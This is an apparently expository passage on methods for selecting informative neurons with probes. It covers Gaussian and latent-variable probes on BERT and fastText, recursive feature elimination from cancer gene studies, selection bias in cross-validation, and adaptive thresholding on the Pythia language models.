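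This probe is right 80% of the time. Neuron 3 helps only by cancelling noise in neuron 1, like the input that Guyon and Elisseeff constructed. Forward selection misses the pair of neurons 1 and 3 because it starts with neuron 2, the best single neuron at 73%, then adds neuron 1 and reaches 78%. The shortcut makes the search faster but no less path-dependent.

A Gaussian probe can also use differences that a logistic probe can't, such as a difference in variance. Suppose a neuron averages 0 for both tenses, with a standard deviation of 1 in the present and 3 in the past. Mean-difference ranking puts it last, and a logistic probe gives it a weight of zero. The Gaussian probe predicts past tense whenever the activation is more than about 1.6 from zero, and is right 74% of the time.

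### What each step still costs

The search still has to score all 37,175 sets, though it no longer trains a probe for each. The validation data for English tense contain 2,059 words, so choosing 50 neurons means computing a Gaussian density about 153 million times, once for each combination of set, word and tense. Each density also takes more computation as the search goes on, since a density over m neurons takes roughly m² multiplications. The last round scores 719 sets of 50 neurons.

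All the experiments of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, on both kinds of word representation, ran in under three days on a single Tesla K80 graphics processor. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) reports that for grammatical number in English, the Gaussian probe needs a few minutes at most, while retraining a probe for every set of neurons takes multiple hours.

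The search is still slow compared with a ranking. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) describes it as computationally intensive. The software toolkit NeuroX includes a version of the search, and its documentation advises users to request fewer than 400 neurons. This version also scores candidate sets on the training data, so it lacks the protection a validation set gives against choosing sets that score well by chance.

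*Fast forward feature selection for the nonlinear classification of hyperspectral images* (Fauvel, Dechesne and colleagues, 2015) had already used the same shortcut to choose wavelengths for classifying land cover from the air. On images of the area around the Icelandic volcano Hekla, with 50 training pixels per class, about seven of the 157 wavelengths gave 92% accuracy, compared with 90% for a support vector machine that used all of them.

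However, the wavelengths that Fauvel and colleagues selected depended on how they divided the training data for cross-validation. When they tried two ways of dividing it on images of Pavia in Italy, on average only 35% of the chosen wavelengths were identical, and the rest were close neighbours. They attribute this to the stepwise search and the high correlation between adjacent wavelengths. Two different selections of wavelengths are easy to recognise as nearly equivalent, but BERT's neurons have no such natural order, so two lists of neurons can look unrelated even when they carry much the same information.

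### Thirty-six languages and two kinds of representation

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues compared two word representations. FastText gives each word one vector of 300 coordinates, whatever sentence it appears in. Multilingual BERT gives each word 768 coordinates that depend on the sentence. The researchers took these from the last layer, and when BERT split a word into pieces, they averaged the vectors of the pieces. Each coordinate counts as a neuron.

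The words and their grammatical labels came from Universal Dependencies, a collection of annotated texts. The search chose neurons by log-likelihood on the validation split, and the final scores came from a separate test split. The experiments excluded any label with fewer than 100 distinct words in any split. Some remaining labels still had fewer training examples than BERT has neurons (Irish plurals had 177), so the probe used a Bayesian prior to keep the covariance matrices usable.

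The search always continued to 50 neurons, even when the log-likelihood fell. A neuron with a few extreme activations can improve most predictions and still lower the log-likelihood, because it makes the probe confidently wrong about a handful of words. Stopping at the first fall would have excluded every neuron selected after that point, including some that raise accuracy.

### Mutual information and the "lower-bound" scores

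Accuracy turned out to be a poor measure for this comparison. In Latin, the probe averaged slightly over 65%, but so did always guessing the most common label. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore rely mainly on normalised mutual information, the share of the uncertainty about the label that the probe removes:

normalised MI = (H + average of log₂ p(correct label)) / H

H is the entropy of the label, which is the uncertainty about it in bits before the probe reads anything. If two labels are equally common, H is 1 bit. If the probe also gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 for every word, the average base-2 logarithm of that probability is −0.32, and the score is 1 − 0.32 = 0.68. The score for Latin was roughly zero.

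Confident mistakes can make the score negative. A probe that gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on 95 of 100 words and one in a billion on the other five is 95% accurate but scores about −0.5. The true information in a set of neurons can't be negative, and a better probe might extract more of it, so the score estimates a lower bound on that information.

Adding a neuron to a set also can't lower the true information, but it can lower the estimate. To correct for this, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues give each set the highest score of any of its subsets. Fifty neurons have about a quadrillion subsets, so the maximum has to come from the sets the search has already scored. If the estimates were 0.30 with 20 neurons, 0.40 with 35 and 0.25 with 50, the score for 50 would be 0.40. They treat accuracy the same way.

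The correction is reasonable for estimating how much information a set holds. But it prevents the curve from ever falling, so the curve goes flat both when the remaining neurons add nothing and when the probe gets worse at using them. For grammatical case in five randomly chosen languages, the uncorrected score started to fall after a certain number of neurons.

### About 10 neurons for fastText and 35 for BERT

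Across all languages and features, two fastText neurons had an average score of 0.306, about twice that of two BERT neurons. With 50 neurons, fastText led by only 0.053. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues conclude that about 10 neurons are enough to encode any of the features in fastText, compared with about 35 in BERT. These counts are closer as shares of the whole vector, at 3.3% for fastText and 4.6% for BERT.

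In the Indic languages, however, two BERT neurons carried more grammatical information than two fastText neurons. With 50 neurons, BERT also did better on animacy, gender and number. Even in BERT, two neurons largely separate present-tense verbs from past-tense ones in English.

### The pair that the search passed over

The search scores neurons by how much they help a Gaussian probe, so it can miss informative neurons whose activations don't follow a bell curve. Suppose a neuron's activation for plural words is −1 or 1, with equal probability. For singular words it is 0 three quarters of the time, and otherwise −2 or 2, also with equal probability. The activation identifies the label perfectly. But it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for both labels, so the probe fits the same Gaussian to each and the neuron doesn't help it distinguish them.

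Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found a less extreme case in their own data. Two fastText neurons are informative about number in Portuguese, but their activations don't look Gaussian, and the search didn't favour the pair. They found it when they replaced the Gaussian with a mixture of a Gaussian and a Cauchy distribution, which allows for many more extreme values. Antverg and Belinkov later tested the ranking with other probes in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021), and they give the same explanation for some of the neurons the ranking misses.

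The search also chooses different neurons from other methods. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, compared the top neurons that six methods chose for parts of speech in BERT. They measured overlap as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The Gaussian search had an average overlap of 0.086 with the other methods, compared with 0.269 for mean-difference ranking and 0.021 for random choice.

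Fan and colleagues take agreement between methods as a sign that the chosen neurons matter. The Gaussian search does badly by that standard, but some disagreement is expected because forward selection avoids the near-duplicate neurons that one-by-one rankings include.

### One set of weights for every subset

Stańczak and colleagues wanted to keep the shortcut without the Gaussian assumption. Their latent-variable probe is an ordinary linear classifier with a single set of weights, trained so that it works tolerably well on any set of neurons. Each training step goes as follows:

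1. Draw five random sets of neurons.
2. For each set, put zeros in place of all the other neurons and let the classifier predict the label.
3. Adjust the weights to make the correct labels more probable, on average over the five sets.

Training also adjusts how often each neuron is drawn, so that informative neurons come up more often. A bonus for variety keeps the draws from settling on a few sets. The "latent variable" is the set itself, which training treats as an unknown. The Poisson version draws each neuron independently, while the conditional Poisson version first draws a size and then a set of that size. After training, forward selection runs on the validation data as before, with the weights fixed.

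The shared weights have to be a compromise. In the three-neuron example, if training draws each neuron half the time, the best weights are 0.8 on A, 0.8 on B and 0.4 on C.

| Neurons read | R² with the best weights for the set | R² with shared weights |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| A | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| A and B | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| A and C | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| A, B and C | 1.00 | 0.88 |

Every score is lower than with retraining, but forward selection still starts with C and then adds A or B. Training once on all three neurons would instead give C a weight of 0, so C alone would appear to explain nothing.

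### How the two probes compare

Stańczak and colleagues tested the probes on 29 combinations of language and feature in multilingual BERT. They drew 100 random sets of neurons at each size to separate the quality of the probe from that of the search. The table gives averages for the Gaussian probe and the conditional Poisson version of the new probe.

| Neurons drawn | Normalised MI, Gaussian | Normalised MI, latent-variable | Accuracy, Gaussian | Accuracy, latent-variable |
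|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.15 | 0.04 | 69% | 66% |
| 50 | −1.20 | 0.18 | 80% | 73% |
| 100 | −3.97 | 0.31 | 84% | 78% |
| 250 | −61.70 | 0.54 | 88% | 86% |
| 500 | −413.80 | 0.69 | 88% | 92% |
| 768 | −1,067.08 | 0.71 | 87% | 93% |

The Gaussian probe is more accurate up to 250 neurons, but its information score falls sharply because it is very overconfident when it is wrong. A few very bad cases cause much of the drop in the average. The latent-variable probe had higher mutual information in only half of the individual comparisons with 10 neurons and 58% with 50, but in 99% with 250. The overconfidence also affects the search, which uses log-likelihood to choose each neuron to add.

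These figures also weaken a 2020 finding by Torroba Hennigen and colleagues that a probe reading 50 well-chosen neurons was about as accurate as one reading the full vector. They used the Gaussian probe for both measurements. In the later tests, that probe averages 87% on the full BERT vector, while a plain linear probe trained on all 768 neurons averages 95%. The Gaussian probe therefore probably missed some of the information beyond the first 50 neurons.

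Sharing weights lowers the latent-variable probe's performance mainly when it reads few neurons. For six of the 29 combinations, Stańczak and colleagues also retrained a linear probe for each random set of neurons. With 50 neurons, retraining raised the information score from 0.21 to 0.36 and accuracy from 65% to 75%. With 500 neurons, it raised the information score only from 0.77 to 0.79. Replacing the linear classifier with a small neural network raised the 50-neuron information score from 0.21 to 0.26.

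When each probe chose its own neurons by forward selection, the Gaussian probe did slightly better with few neurons and much worse with many. On these scores, there is little reason to prefer the newer probe for listing five or ten neurons, but it is the better choice for tracing how information accumulates over dozens or hundreds.

Forward selection picks at least some of the same neurons across datasets. Stańczak and colleagues compared the top 30 neurons for number in different languages. Two random lists of that length would share about one neuron. The lists for Russian, Polish, Portuguese, English and Arabic overlapped significantly more than chance, as did the Russian and Polish lists for case. *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues, 2022) used the faster Poisson version to extend the comparison to 43 languages and 14 grammatical categories. It again found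 significant overlap, which varied with the category, how closely related the languages were and how much text in those languages the model was trained on.

*Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (2024) applies the same method to BLOOM, a family of multilingual language models whose vectors have up to 2,048 neurons. At that width, choosing 50 neurons by retraining would take 101,175 fits per feature.

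## Recursive elimination of genes, the origin of pruning with retraining

Pruning by weight size, with retraining after each removal, became a standard method through cancer research. Guyon, Weston and colleagues (2002) called it recursive feature elimination (RFE) in *Gene Selection for Cancer Classification using Support Vector Machines*. A "feature" is an input to the classifier, and in their work each input was a gene. A DNA microarray measures the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample. The researchers wanted to select only a few, because a diagnostic test on a few genes costs less and its relevance is easier to verify.

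They used two datasets. The leukaemia dataset covers 7,129 genes in 72 patients, each with one of two types of the disease, and is split into 38 patients for training and 34 for testing. The colon dataset covers 2,000 genes in 62 tissue samples, 40 cancerous and 22 normal.

Their classifier was a linear support vector machine (SVM). Like a logistic probe, it computes a weighted sum of its inputs, but it is trained to find the boundary with the widest gap between the two classes. Its weights therefore depend only on the samples closest to the boundary. RFE trains the SVM, removes the gene with the smallest squared weight and retrains on the rest, repeating until no genes are left. Genes removed later rank higher.

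### Why the squared weight approximates the loss

Let J be the quantity that training minimises. At the minimum its slope is zero, so changing the weights by small amounts δ raises J by about

ΔJ ≈ ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ δᵢ δⱼ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of J. Removing input i sets its weight to zero, so δᵢ = −wᵢ. If the other weights stay where they are, only one term remains:

ΔJᵢ ≈ ½ Hᵢᵢ wᵢ²

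LeCun, Denker and Solla had used this formula in 1990 to prune neural networks. If Hᵢᵢ is the same for every input, the input with the smallest squared weight also has the smallest estimated loss. A linear SVM minimises ½‖w‖² under constraints, so Hᵢᵢ is 1 and the estimate is ½wᵢ². For least squares, with J as half the average squared error, Hᵢᵢ is the variance of input i.

The squared weight is therefore misleading when inputs have unequal scales. Guyon and colleagues put the genes on a common scale by subtracting each gene's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

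Correlated inputs cause a problem that rescaling can't fix. The formula holds the other weights still, but retraining lets them make up for the missing input. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, derive the loss when all the other weights readjust:

ΔJᵢ ≈ wᵢ² / (2 [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ)

For least squares this is exact, and it equals half the squared weight times the part of the input's variance that the other inputs can't predict. Removing an input that the others predict well therefore barely increases the loss, even if its weight is large.

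Suppose y = P + Q + 0.6R, where all three inputs have variance 1, P and Q have a correlation of 0.9, and R is independent of both. The squared weights are 1, 1 and 0.36, so RFE drops R, and the remaining pair explains 91% of the label's variance. Dropping P instead would leave 95%, because Q can replace most of P's contribution. Retraining can't correct this choice because RFE retrains only after removing R.

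Hassibi and Stork found a similar failure in a network of nine weights that computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. After they removed the smallest weight, no amount of retraining let the network do the task. Their formula picked a different weight to remove, and the network still worked perfectly without it.

For a linear probe, the better formula takes little extra computation, since inverting one matrix gives the loss for every neuron at once. Pruning a least-squares probe this way takes no more fits than pruning by weight size. But the formula measures the loss on the training data, which may differ from the loss on held-out data.

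### A duplicate input shows why retraining matters

Suppose a probe predicts y = A + 0.6B from A, B and A′, where A and B are independent with variance 1 and A′ is an exact copy of A. A least-squares fit with a light squared penalty splits the weight on A evenly between A and A′. The table compares dropping inputs one at a time with dropping all but the largest-weight input at once.

| Stage | Weight on A | Weight on A′ | Weight on B | Variance explained |
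|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three inputs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 100% |
| Drop A′ and retrain | 1 | – | 0.6 | 100% |
| Then drop B and retrain | 1 | – | – | 74% |
| Cut straight from three inputs to one | – | – | 0.6 | 26% |

B has the largest weight in the first fit only because A's weight is split between two copies. After one copy is removed, retraining doubles the weight on the other, which then exceeds B's.

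Which copy survives is arbitrary. A and A′ have equal weights, so the choice may depend on their order in the list. With near-copies, it may depend on small random differences in the sample. Guyon and colleagues give a similar example with two copies of one input and three of another, and note that several removal orders are equally valid. In their experiments on gene data, a slight change in the set of genes often produced a completely different ranking.

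Retraining doesn't always stop RFE from keeping duplicates. If y = A + 0.4B and the features include two copies of A, the first fit gives each copy a weight of 0.5 and B a weight of 0.4. RFE therefore drops B and loses 14% of the variance. Pruning by performance would have dropped a copy of A without losing any.

### Dropping many genes at once

On a Pentium processor, removing one gene at a time took about 15 minutes for the colon data and three hours for the leukaemia data. Ranking the genes by a statistic took about a second. For some of their leukaemia experiments, Guyon and colleagues therefore cut the 7,129 genes to 4,096 and then halved the set repeatedly, which takes 13 fits to reach a single gene.

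They report that removing one gene at a time gives better results than removing genes in chunks, but that the differences are significant only for sets of fewer than 100 genes. They suggest removing chunks at first and single genes once a few hundred are left. *Evaluation of gene importance in microarray data based upon probability of selection* follows this advice and switches to single genes when 256 remain. In a layer of 16,384 neurons, halving down to 256 and then removing one neuron at a time would reach five neurons with 258 fits, compared with 16,380 for removing one at a time from the start.

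Removing inputs in large chunks is risky when a chunk can contain every copy of an important input. Suppose the label is the sum of A and ten weaker inputs, each multiplied by 0.3, with all eleven independent and of variance 1. If A appears ten times, each copy gets a weight of 0.1. Dropping half of the 20 inputs at once then removes every copy of A, and the ten weaker inputs explain 47% of the variance. Dropping ten inputs one at a time leaves three copies of A and seven weaker inputs, which explain 86%.

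Ding and Wilkins (2006), in *Improving the Performance of SVM-RFE to Select Genes in Microarray Data*, also remove genes in chunks, using ideas from simulated annealing, a randomised search method. They report gene sets very similar to those ordinary RFE selects. scikit-learn's *RFE* removes one input per round by default, but the user can set a larger number or a percentage. Gurnee and colleagues later chose neurons in language models by shrinking the set of candidates on a fixed schedule.

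### Accuracy with a few genes

Guyon and colleagues compared RFE with a ranking that Golub and colleagues had used in 1999. Each gene's score is the difference between its averages in the two classes divided by the sum of its standard deviations in those classes, so this is a mean-difference ranking adjusted for spread. The table gives the accuracy of an SVM on the 34 leukaemia test samples.

| Genes | Chosen by RFE | Chosen by ranking |
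|---|---|---|
| 7,129 (all) | 85% | 85% |
| 64 | 94% | 97% |
| 16 | 100% | 94% |
| 8 | 100% | 91% |
| 4 | 91% | 88% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 1 | 79% | 79% |

Each patient accounts for three percentage points, so these gaps are small. At the best size for each method, RFE made no errors and the ranking made one. On this measure, Guyon and colleagues were 84% confident that RFE's genes were better, short of the usual 95%. The two methods chose mostly different genes, sharing at most a quarter in sets of 16 or fewer. The top-ranked genes largely repeated the same information, while those from RFE complemented one another.

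On the colon data, Guyon and colleagues first trained an SVM on 31 samples and tested it on the other 31. With eight genes, the SVM made three errors using the genes from RFE and five using those from the ranking. They then selected genes on all 62 samples and measured accuracy by leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out one sample at a time. With four genes, accuracy was 98% for RFE and 86% for the ranking.

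In the colon data, normal samples tend to contain more muscle cells than tumours do, so a classifier can do well by detecting muscle instead of the cancer itself. Both methods ranked a muscle gene first when trained on 31 samples, but with all 62, the highest muscle gene came fifth in the simple ranking and 41st in RFE's. A neuron probe can similarly rely on a property that merely accompanies the feature.

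A more thorough search than RFE did worse on test samples. Starting from a set of leukaemia genes that RFE had selected, Guyon and colleagues tried combinations exhaustively and easily found a pair with no leave-one-out errors on the training samples, but it misclassified 13 of the 34 test samples. They suggest that RFE's restricted search limits overfitting, but say they don't understand how.

### Selection bias and its remedy

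The 98% figure for the colon data is flawed because leave-one-out testing kept each sample out of the SVM's training, but the genes had already been chosen using all the samples. In *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) measured the effect of this by randomly splitting the colon data into training and test halves 50 times and running RFE only on the training half. The lowest average test error was 17.5%, with 26 genes.

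Using all 62 colon samples, Ambroise and McLachlan estimated that the uncorrected error was 10 to 15 percentage points too low. For leukaemia, where the classes are easier to separate, the gap was 2 to 3 points. The estimated bias almost disappeared when they left out six colon samples with doubtful labels. But they point out that any method looks good once the hard cases are removed.

Forward selection had the same problem. With three genes, correction raised its error estimate from 6.5% to about 15% on the colon data and from zero to about 5% on the leukaemia data. RFE with an SVM had a corrected error 2 or 3 percentage points lower than forward selection with Fisher's linear discriminant, another linear classifier.

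Ambroise and McLachlan then shuffled the colon labels so that the genes could not predict them. RFE still found sets of 128 genes with an uncorrected error near zero. The corrected estimates were between 40 and 45%, about what guessing would give with 40 samples of one kind and 22 of the other. In *Entropy-based gene ranking without selection bias*, RFE appeared perfect on pure noise with only 20 inputs.

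The remedy is to repeat the whole selection inside each fold of the cross-validation, starting again from all the genes and testing only on the samples set aside. Ambroise and McLachlan recommend ten folds. They note that the genes selected in a fold will generally include at most a few from the original selection. Because the selected genes may differ between folds, the result estimates the error of the whole procedure.

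Choosing how many genes to keep can introduce a milder bias. *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* (Lai, Reinders and colleagues, 2006) describes studies that select genes on training data but then report the set size with the best validation score. Guyon and colleagues' perfect leukaemia score with 8 or 16 genes has this weakness, because they picked those sizes by their test results. Choosing the size with a second cross-validation inside each training fold avoids the bias.

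With this protection, Lai and colleagues compared selection methods on seven cancer datasets. On six of them, no method that evaluates genes jointly, including RFE, detectably improved on both simple rankings and using every gene. On the seventh, the colon data, a search over pairs of genes did. They conclude that 47 to 145 samples per dataset are too few to detect useful combinations reliably. Probing studies often have thousands of examples, so joint selection is more likely to help there.

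Pruning can shorten the list of genes even when it doesn't improve accuracy. In Ambroise and McLachlan's corrected tests, the error stayed almost constant as RFE cut the number of genes from thousands to about 64, then rose sharply as it removed more.

### Choosing neurons without selection bias

The rule that test examples play no part in the search also applies to choosing the initial shortlist, the number of neurons and the penalty strength. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026) follows this rule for probes that predict whether a document is relevant to a search query. It chooses the layer and the penalty on validation data, then tests the selected probe once on untouched data. Within each language, it also keeps all examples of a query in the same split, so the probe can't gain from having seen the query in training.

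A single test set is enough when labelled text is plentiful. With few examples, cross-validation is needed, and the whole neuron search has to run again in each fold. Choosing five neurons out of 768 with ten folds takes 7,640 fits with pruning by weight size and 38,300 with forward selection. A useful check is to shuffle the labels and rerun everything, since the test score should then fall to chance.

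Another useful check is to compare the selected neurons with random sets of the same size, as *NeuroActiSep* does. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* selects neurons with the Lasso and retrains a probe on them. The advantage of these neurons over random sets likewise grows as the sets shrink.

A clean test score still can't show that the chosen neurons are the only ones that would work, since A and A′ would score the same on any test set. Repeating the selection on different samples shows how much the list varies. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* chooses the penalty and sample size that make repeated selections overlap most while keeping at least 50 neurons in each.

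## Adaptive thresholding on the Pythia language models

Language models have far more layers to search than the gene studies had datasets, so the computation each search takes matters more. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons in the seven Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI trained on the same text in the same order. A neuron here is a unit just after the nonlinearity in a layer. The smallest model has 70 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and six layers of 2,048 neurons each. The largest has 6.9 billion parameters and 32 layers of 16,384 neurons each.

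The seven models have 146 layers in total, so probing for more than 100 features gives at least 14,600 combinations of layer and feature. Choosing eight neurons for each combination by forward selection, even from a shortlist of 1,024, would take about 119 million probe fits. Gurnee and colleagues proposed adaptive thresholding, a form of pruning that can require only about a dozen fits per combination.

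### From 1,024 neurons down to one

1. Rank all the neurons in the layer by mean difference and keep the top 1,024.
2. Train a logistic probe on them with an elastic-net penalty.
3. Keep the neurons with the largest absolute weights. Their number, kₜ, is the next size on a fixed schedule.
4. Retrain the probe on those neurons, and return to step 3 until the schedule ends.

The elastic-net penalty combines two ways of discouraging large weights:

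λ [ ρ Σ |wᵢ| + (1 − ρ)/2 · Σ wᵢ² ]

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets the mix of its two terms. The first term is the Lasso's penalty, which pushes many weights to exactly zero, and the second is the squared penalty. Under the first term alone, the penalty is the same however two identical neurons share their weight, so either could end up with nearly all of it. Adding some of the second term makes an even split the best one, and retraining then corrects the weights if a cut removes only one copy.

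One run yields a probe for every size on the schedule, and the sets are nested.

The schedule can shrink the set of neurons quickly at first and slowly at the end. *ESSI* (Baker, 2026), a study of an image generator, follows the code that Gurnee and colleagues published. It starts from 64 candidates and reduces them to 32, 16, 12, 10 and 8, then through every size down to 1. The penalty's strength is 20/k for a set of k neurons, so it is 64 times stronger for one neuron than for 64. As the set shrinks, ρ rises from 0.1 to 0.9, which changes the penalty from mostly squared to mostly like the Lasso's.

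### What the first cut can lose

Mean difference measures each neuron separately, so the first cut can discard neurons that are useful only in combination with others. In the three-neuron tense example for the Gaussian probe, neuron 3 has the same average for both tenses and helps only by cancelling noise in neuron 1.

A logistic probe on all three neurons gives them weights of 2.8, 1.2 and −2.2. Pruning by weight size therefore drops neuron 2 and keeps neurons 1 and 3, the best pair, which is right 80% of the time. But if a first cut by mean difference keeps only two neurons, it drops neuron 3 before any probe is trained on it. The remaining pair is right 78% of the time, and no later step can improve on that. The loss would be larger with a noise correlation of 0.95 instead of 0.8, because neurons 1 and 3 would be right about 95% of the time and the first cut would still drop neuron 3.

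A feature that several neurons represent jointly isn't always at risk. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that respond to the phrase "social security" and also to many unrelated phrases. None of them identifies the phrase reliably, but the sum of their activations separates it almost perfectly from the other word combinations observed. Each neuron is more active on the phrase than on either word without the other, so each has its own mean difference, which can keep it from being cut.

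The cut also removes a larger share of neurons in larger models. It keeps half the neurons in a layer of the smallest Pythia model but only one in 16 in the largest. Gurnee and colleagues made this cut to save computation and report no results without it, so how much it reduces accuracy is unknown.

### Counting fits and counting inputs

The number of fits can be a misleading measure of compute, because larger probes take longer to train. The table also gives the total number of neurons read across all fits, starting from the 1,024 that remain after the first cut.

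| Method | Probe fits | Neurons read, summed over all fits |
|---|---|---|
| Halving down to one | 11 | 2,047 |
| Halving to 16, then Baker's smaller steps | 17 | 2,090 |
| Halving to 64, then one at a time | 68 | 4,000 |
| Forward selection of eight | 8,164 | 36,696 |
| Pruning by weight size, one at a time | 1,024 | 524,800 |
| Pruning by performance, one at a time | 524,799 | about 358 million |

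Forward selection trains eight times as many probes as pruning one neuron at a time by weight size, but its probes read only a fourteenth as many neurons in total. Each reads at most eight neurons, while the pruning probes read 512 on average.

Halving needs the fewest fits and reads the fewest neurons in total. Its first fit accounts for half of that total, so smaller steps near the end add very little. Baker's schedule has six more fits than halving but reads only 43 more neurons. Even removing neurons one at a time from 64 downwards keeps the total at about a ninth of forward selection's. Guyon and colleagues had found that gradual removal made a significant difference only for small sets of genes, and these schedules likewise take smaller steps when few neurons remain.

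The sum is still only a rough guide to running time, because every fit has fixed overhead and a probe on many overlapping neurons may need more passes over the data to converge. Forward selection is also easier to run in parallel than pruning, in which each fit depends on the previous one. The 1,024 fits in the first round of forward selection don't depend on one another, so with enough processors the whole search takes eight rounds.

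### More than 100 features

Gurnee and colleagues drew their features from ten collections. Some features describe a whole text, such as the programming language of a source file or the language of a speech in the European Parliament. For these, the probe reads each neuron's average activation over the text. Other features describe single tokens, such as parts of speech, verb tense or capital letters. Still others are facts about people, such as their occupation, which the probe must predict from the activations on the surname.

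The choice of examples without the feature partly determines which neurons a search finds. To probe for a compound such as "social security", Gurnee and colleagues used 2,000 texts ending in the phrase, 4,000 with the first word followed by something else, and 4,000 with the second word preceded by something else. A neuron that responds to "security" in any context scores badly on this dataset, but it would have scored well if the other examples had been random text.

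Some single neurons matched a feature closely. In the 1-billion-parameter model, neuron 3,108 of layer 6 responds to the word "return" only in Go programs, though many programming languages use the word. Other neurons were looser matches, such as one that the search found for passive verbs in the largest model, which responds to all passive verbs but also to neighbouring prepositions and some other participles.

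### Six ways of choosing up to eight neurons

Gurnee and colleagues compared six ways of choosing sets of one to eight neurons. They retrained a logistic probe on each set and measured F1 on held-out examples. The table shows the F1 from the best layer for each model and feature, averaged over models and features.

| Method | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 8 | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.712 | 0.755 | 0.3 s |
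| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 s |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 s |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.863 | 0.876 | 0.886 | 32.2 s |
| Logistic-regression weights | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 7.8 s |
| Optimal solver | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.891 | 0.902 | 53.0 s |

Using a selection method instead of choosing neurons at random matters much more than which method is used. One neuron picked by mean difference scores higher than eight random ones. At k = 8, mean difference gains 0.135 over random choice, and the best method gains 0.151 but takes 27 times as long as mean difference. Mutual information takes about 110 times as long as mean difference, yet scores slightly lower at every size.

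Random neurons still do surprisingly well. If a fifth of the examples have a feature, a probe that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of only 0.33. But two choices in the experiment probably raise the scores in the random row. Gurnee and colleagues applied the first cut in all their experiments, so the random neurons may come from the 1,024 with the largest mean differences. They also picked the best layer by the same scores they report. This raises every row a little, but it may raise the random row most, because one lucky draw among as many as 32 layers is enough to produce a high score.

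The F-statistic compares the variation between the two classes with the variation within them. If every neuron is first divided by its overall standard deviation, the F-statistic and mean difference rank neurons in the same order. Baker, following the published code, rescales neurons by a multiple of their standard deviation before ranking them, which would explain why the two rows are almost identical.

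This comparison leaves out adaptive thresholding, so it can't show how much the method gains from repeated retraining. The most similar method in the table ranks neurons by logistic-regression weights. It trains one probe with the Lasso's penalty on the whole shortlist and keeps the k neurons with the largest weights, which amounts to pruning in a single step. It is the best method at k = 8 but, apart from random choice, the worst at k = 1. The poor result at k = 1 could occur because a strong neuron shares its weight with near-copies, as happened when a single cut from three inputs to one kept the weaker signal. Gradual pruning with retraining should help most in that case, but the table doesn't test this.

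The ranking of the two simple methods also changes with the data. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) repeats the comparison on data with correlated features. Logistic-regression weights did better there with few neurons, and mean difference generally overtook them between five and ten neurons, the reverse of the order on Pythia. A difference of one or two hundredths in F1 is therefore weak evidence for choosing one method over the other on a new dataset.

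Two methods with similar scores can also choose very different neurons. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* compares the neurons chosen by a Lasso-penalised probe with neurons that separate the classes well individually. The overlap, the number of shared neurons divided by the number on either list, was only 0.05 to 0.19. This is partly because the lists differed in length. For four of the text generators, the probe's list was four to 13 times shorter, so the overlap could be at most 0.25 even if the longer list contained all of the shorter one. But for text from GPT-2, both lists had about 85 neurons, and even the highest overlap, 0.19, would mean that they shared only about 27.

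### How a simpler method can beat the optimal solver

The optimal solver scores lower than logistic-regression weights at k = 6 and above, and slightly lower than mean difference at k = 1. It is optimal only for a narrower problem than finding the neurons with the best F1.

The solver looks for the k neurons on which a support vector machine reaches the lowest training objective. It avoids trying every set by computing bounds:

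1. Train the classifier on one set of k neurons. The solution also gives a lower limit on the objective for every other set.
2. Combine all the limits found so far, and pick the set that could have the lowest objective.
3. Train the classifier on that set, which adds another limit.
4. Stop when no set could do better than the best one already found.

The solver can prove that a set is optimal without training a classifier on every other set, but it can still take a long time. Gurnee and colleagues therefore gave it only the 50 neurons with the largest mean differences. There are about 537 million ways to choose eight neurons from 50, compared with about 29 quintillion from the 1,024 available to the logistic probe. The best eight of the 1,024 may well include a neuron that ranks 51st or lower.

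They also stopped the solver after a minute and used the best set it had found. It often reached this limit, especially at larger k, and the resulting set may not be optimal even among the 50.

The third reason, which applies even when the solver finishes, is that the solver's objective differs from the measure used in the comparison. The solver minimises the hinge loss, which penalises examples that fall on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, plus a squared penalty on the weights. Gurnee and colleagues often had to set that penalty high to make the solver converge faster. The comparison uses the F1 of a retrained logistic probe on new examples. With k = 1 the solver has only 50 sets to consider, so the time limit should hardly matter, and the difference in objective is enough to explain a gap of 0.001.

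### When to use each method

Gurnee and colleagues recommend mean difference when speed matters most, adaptive thresholding for covering a wide range of k when there is more time, and the optimal solver for formal guarantees. They also suggest using a fast ranking to find the relevant layers and neurons, then the solver to improve and check the result.

They justify adaptive thresholding more by its convenience than by its accuracy. One run covers every set size, and each probe uses the previous one. More recent studies often use the computation for other steps. Shabalin and Piotrowski, for example, rank by mean difference and then train 12 probes for each set, 11 to tune the penalty and one final probe, which is about as many fits as a halving schedule takes.

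### Sweeping from 256 neurons to one

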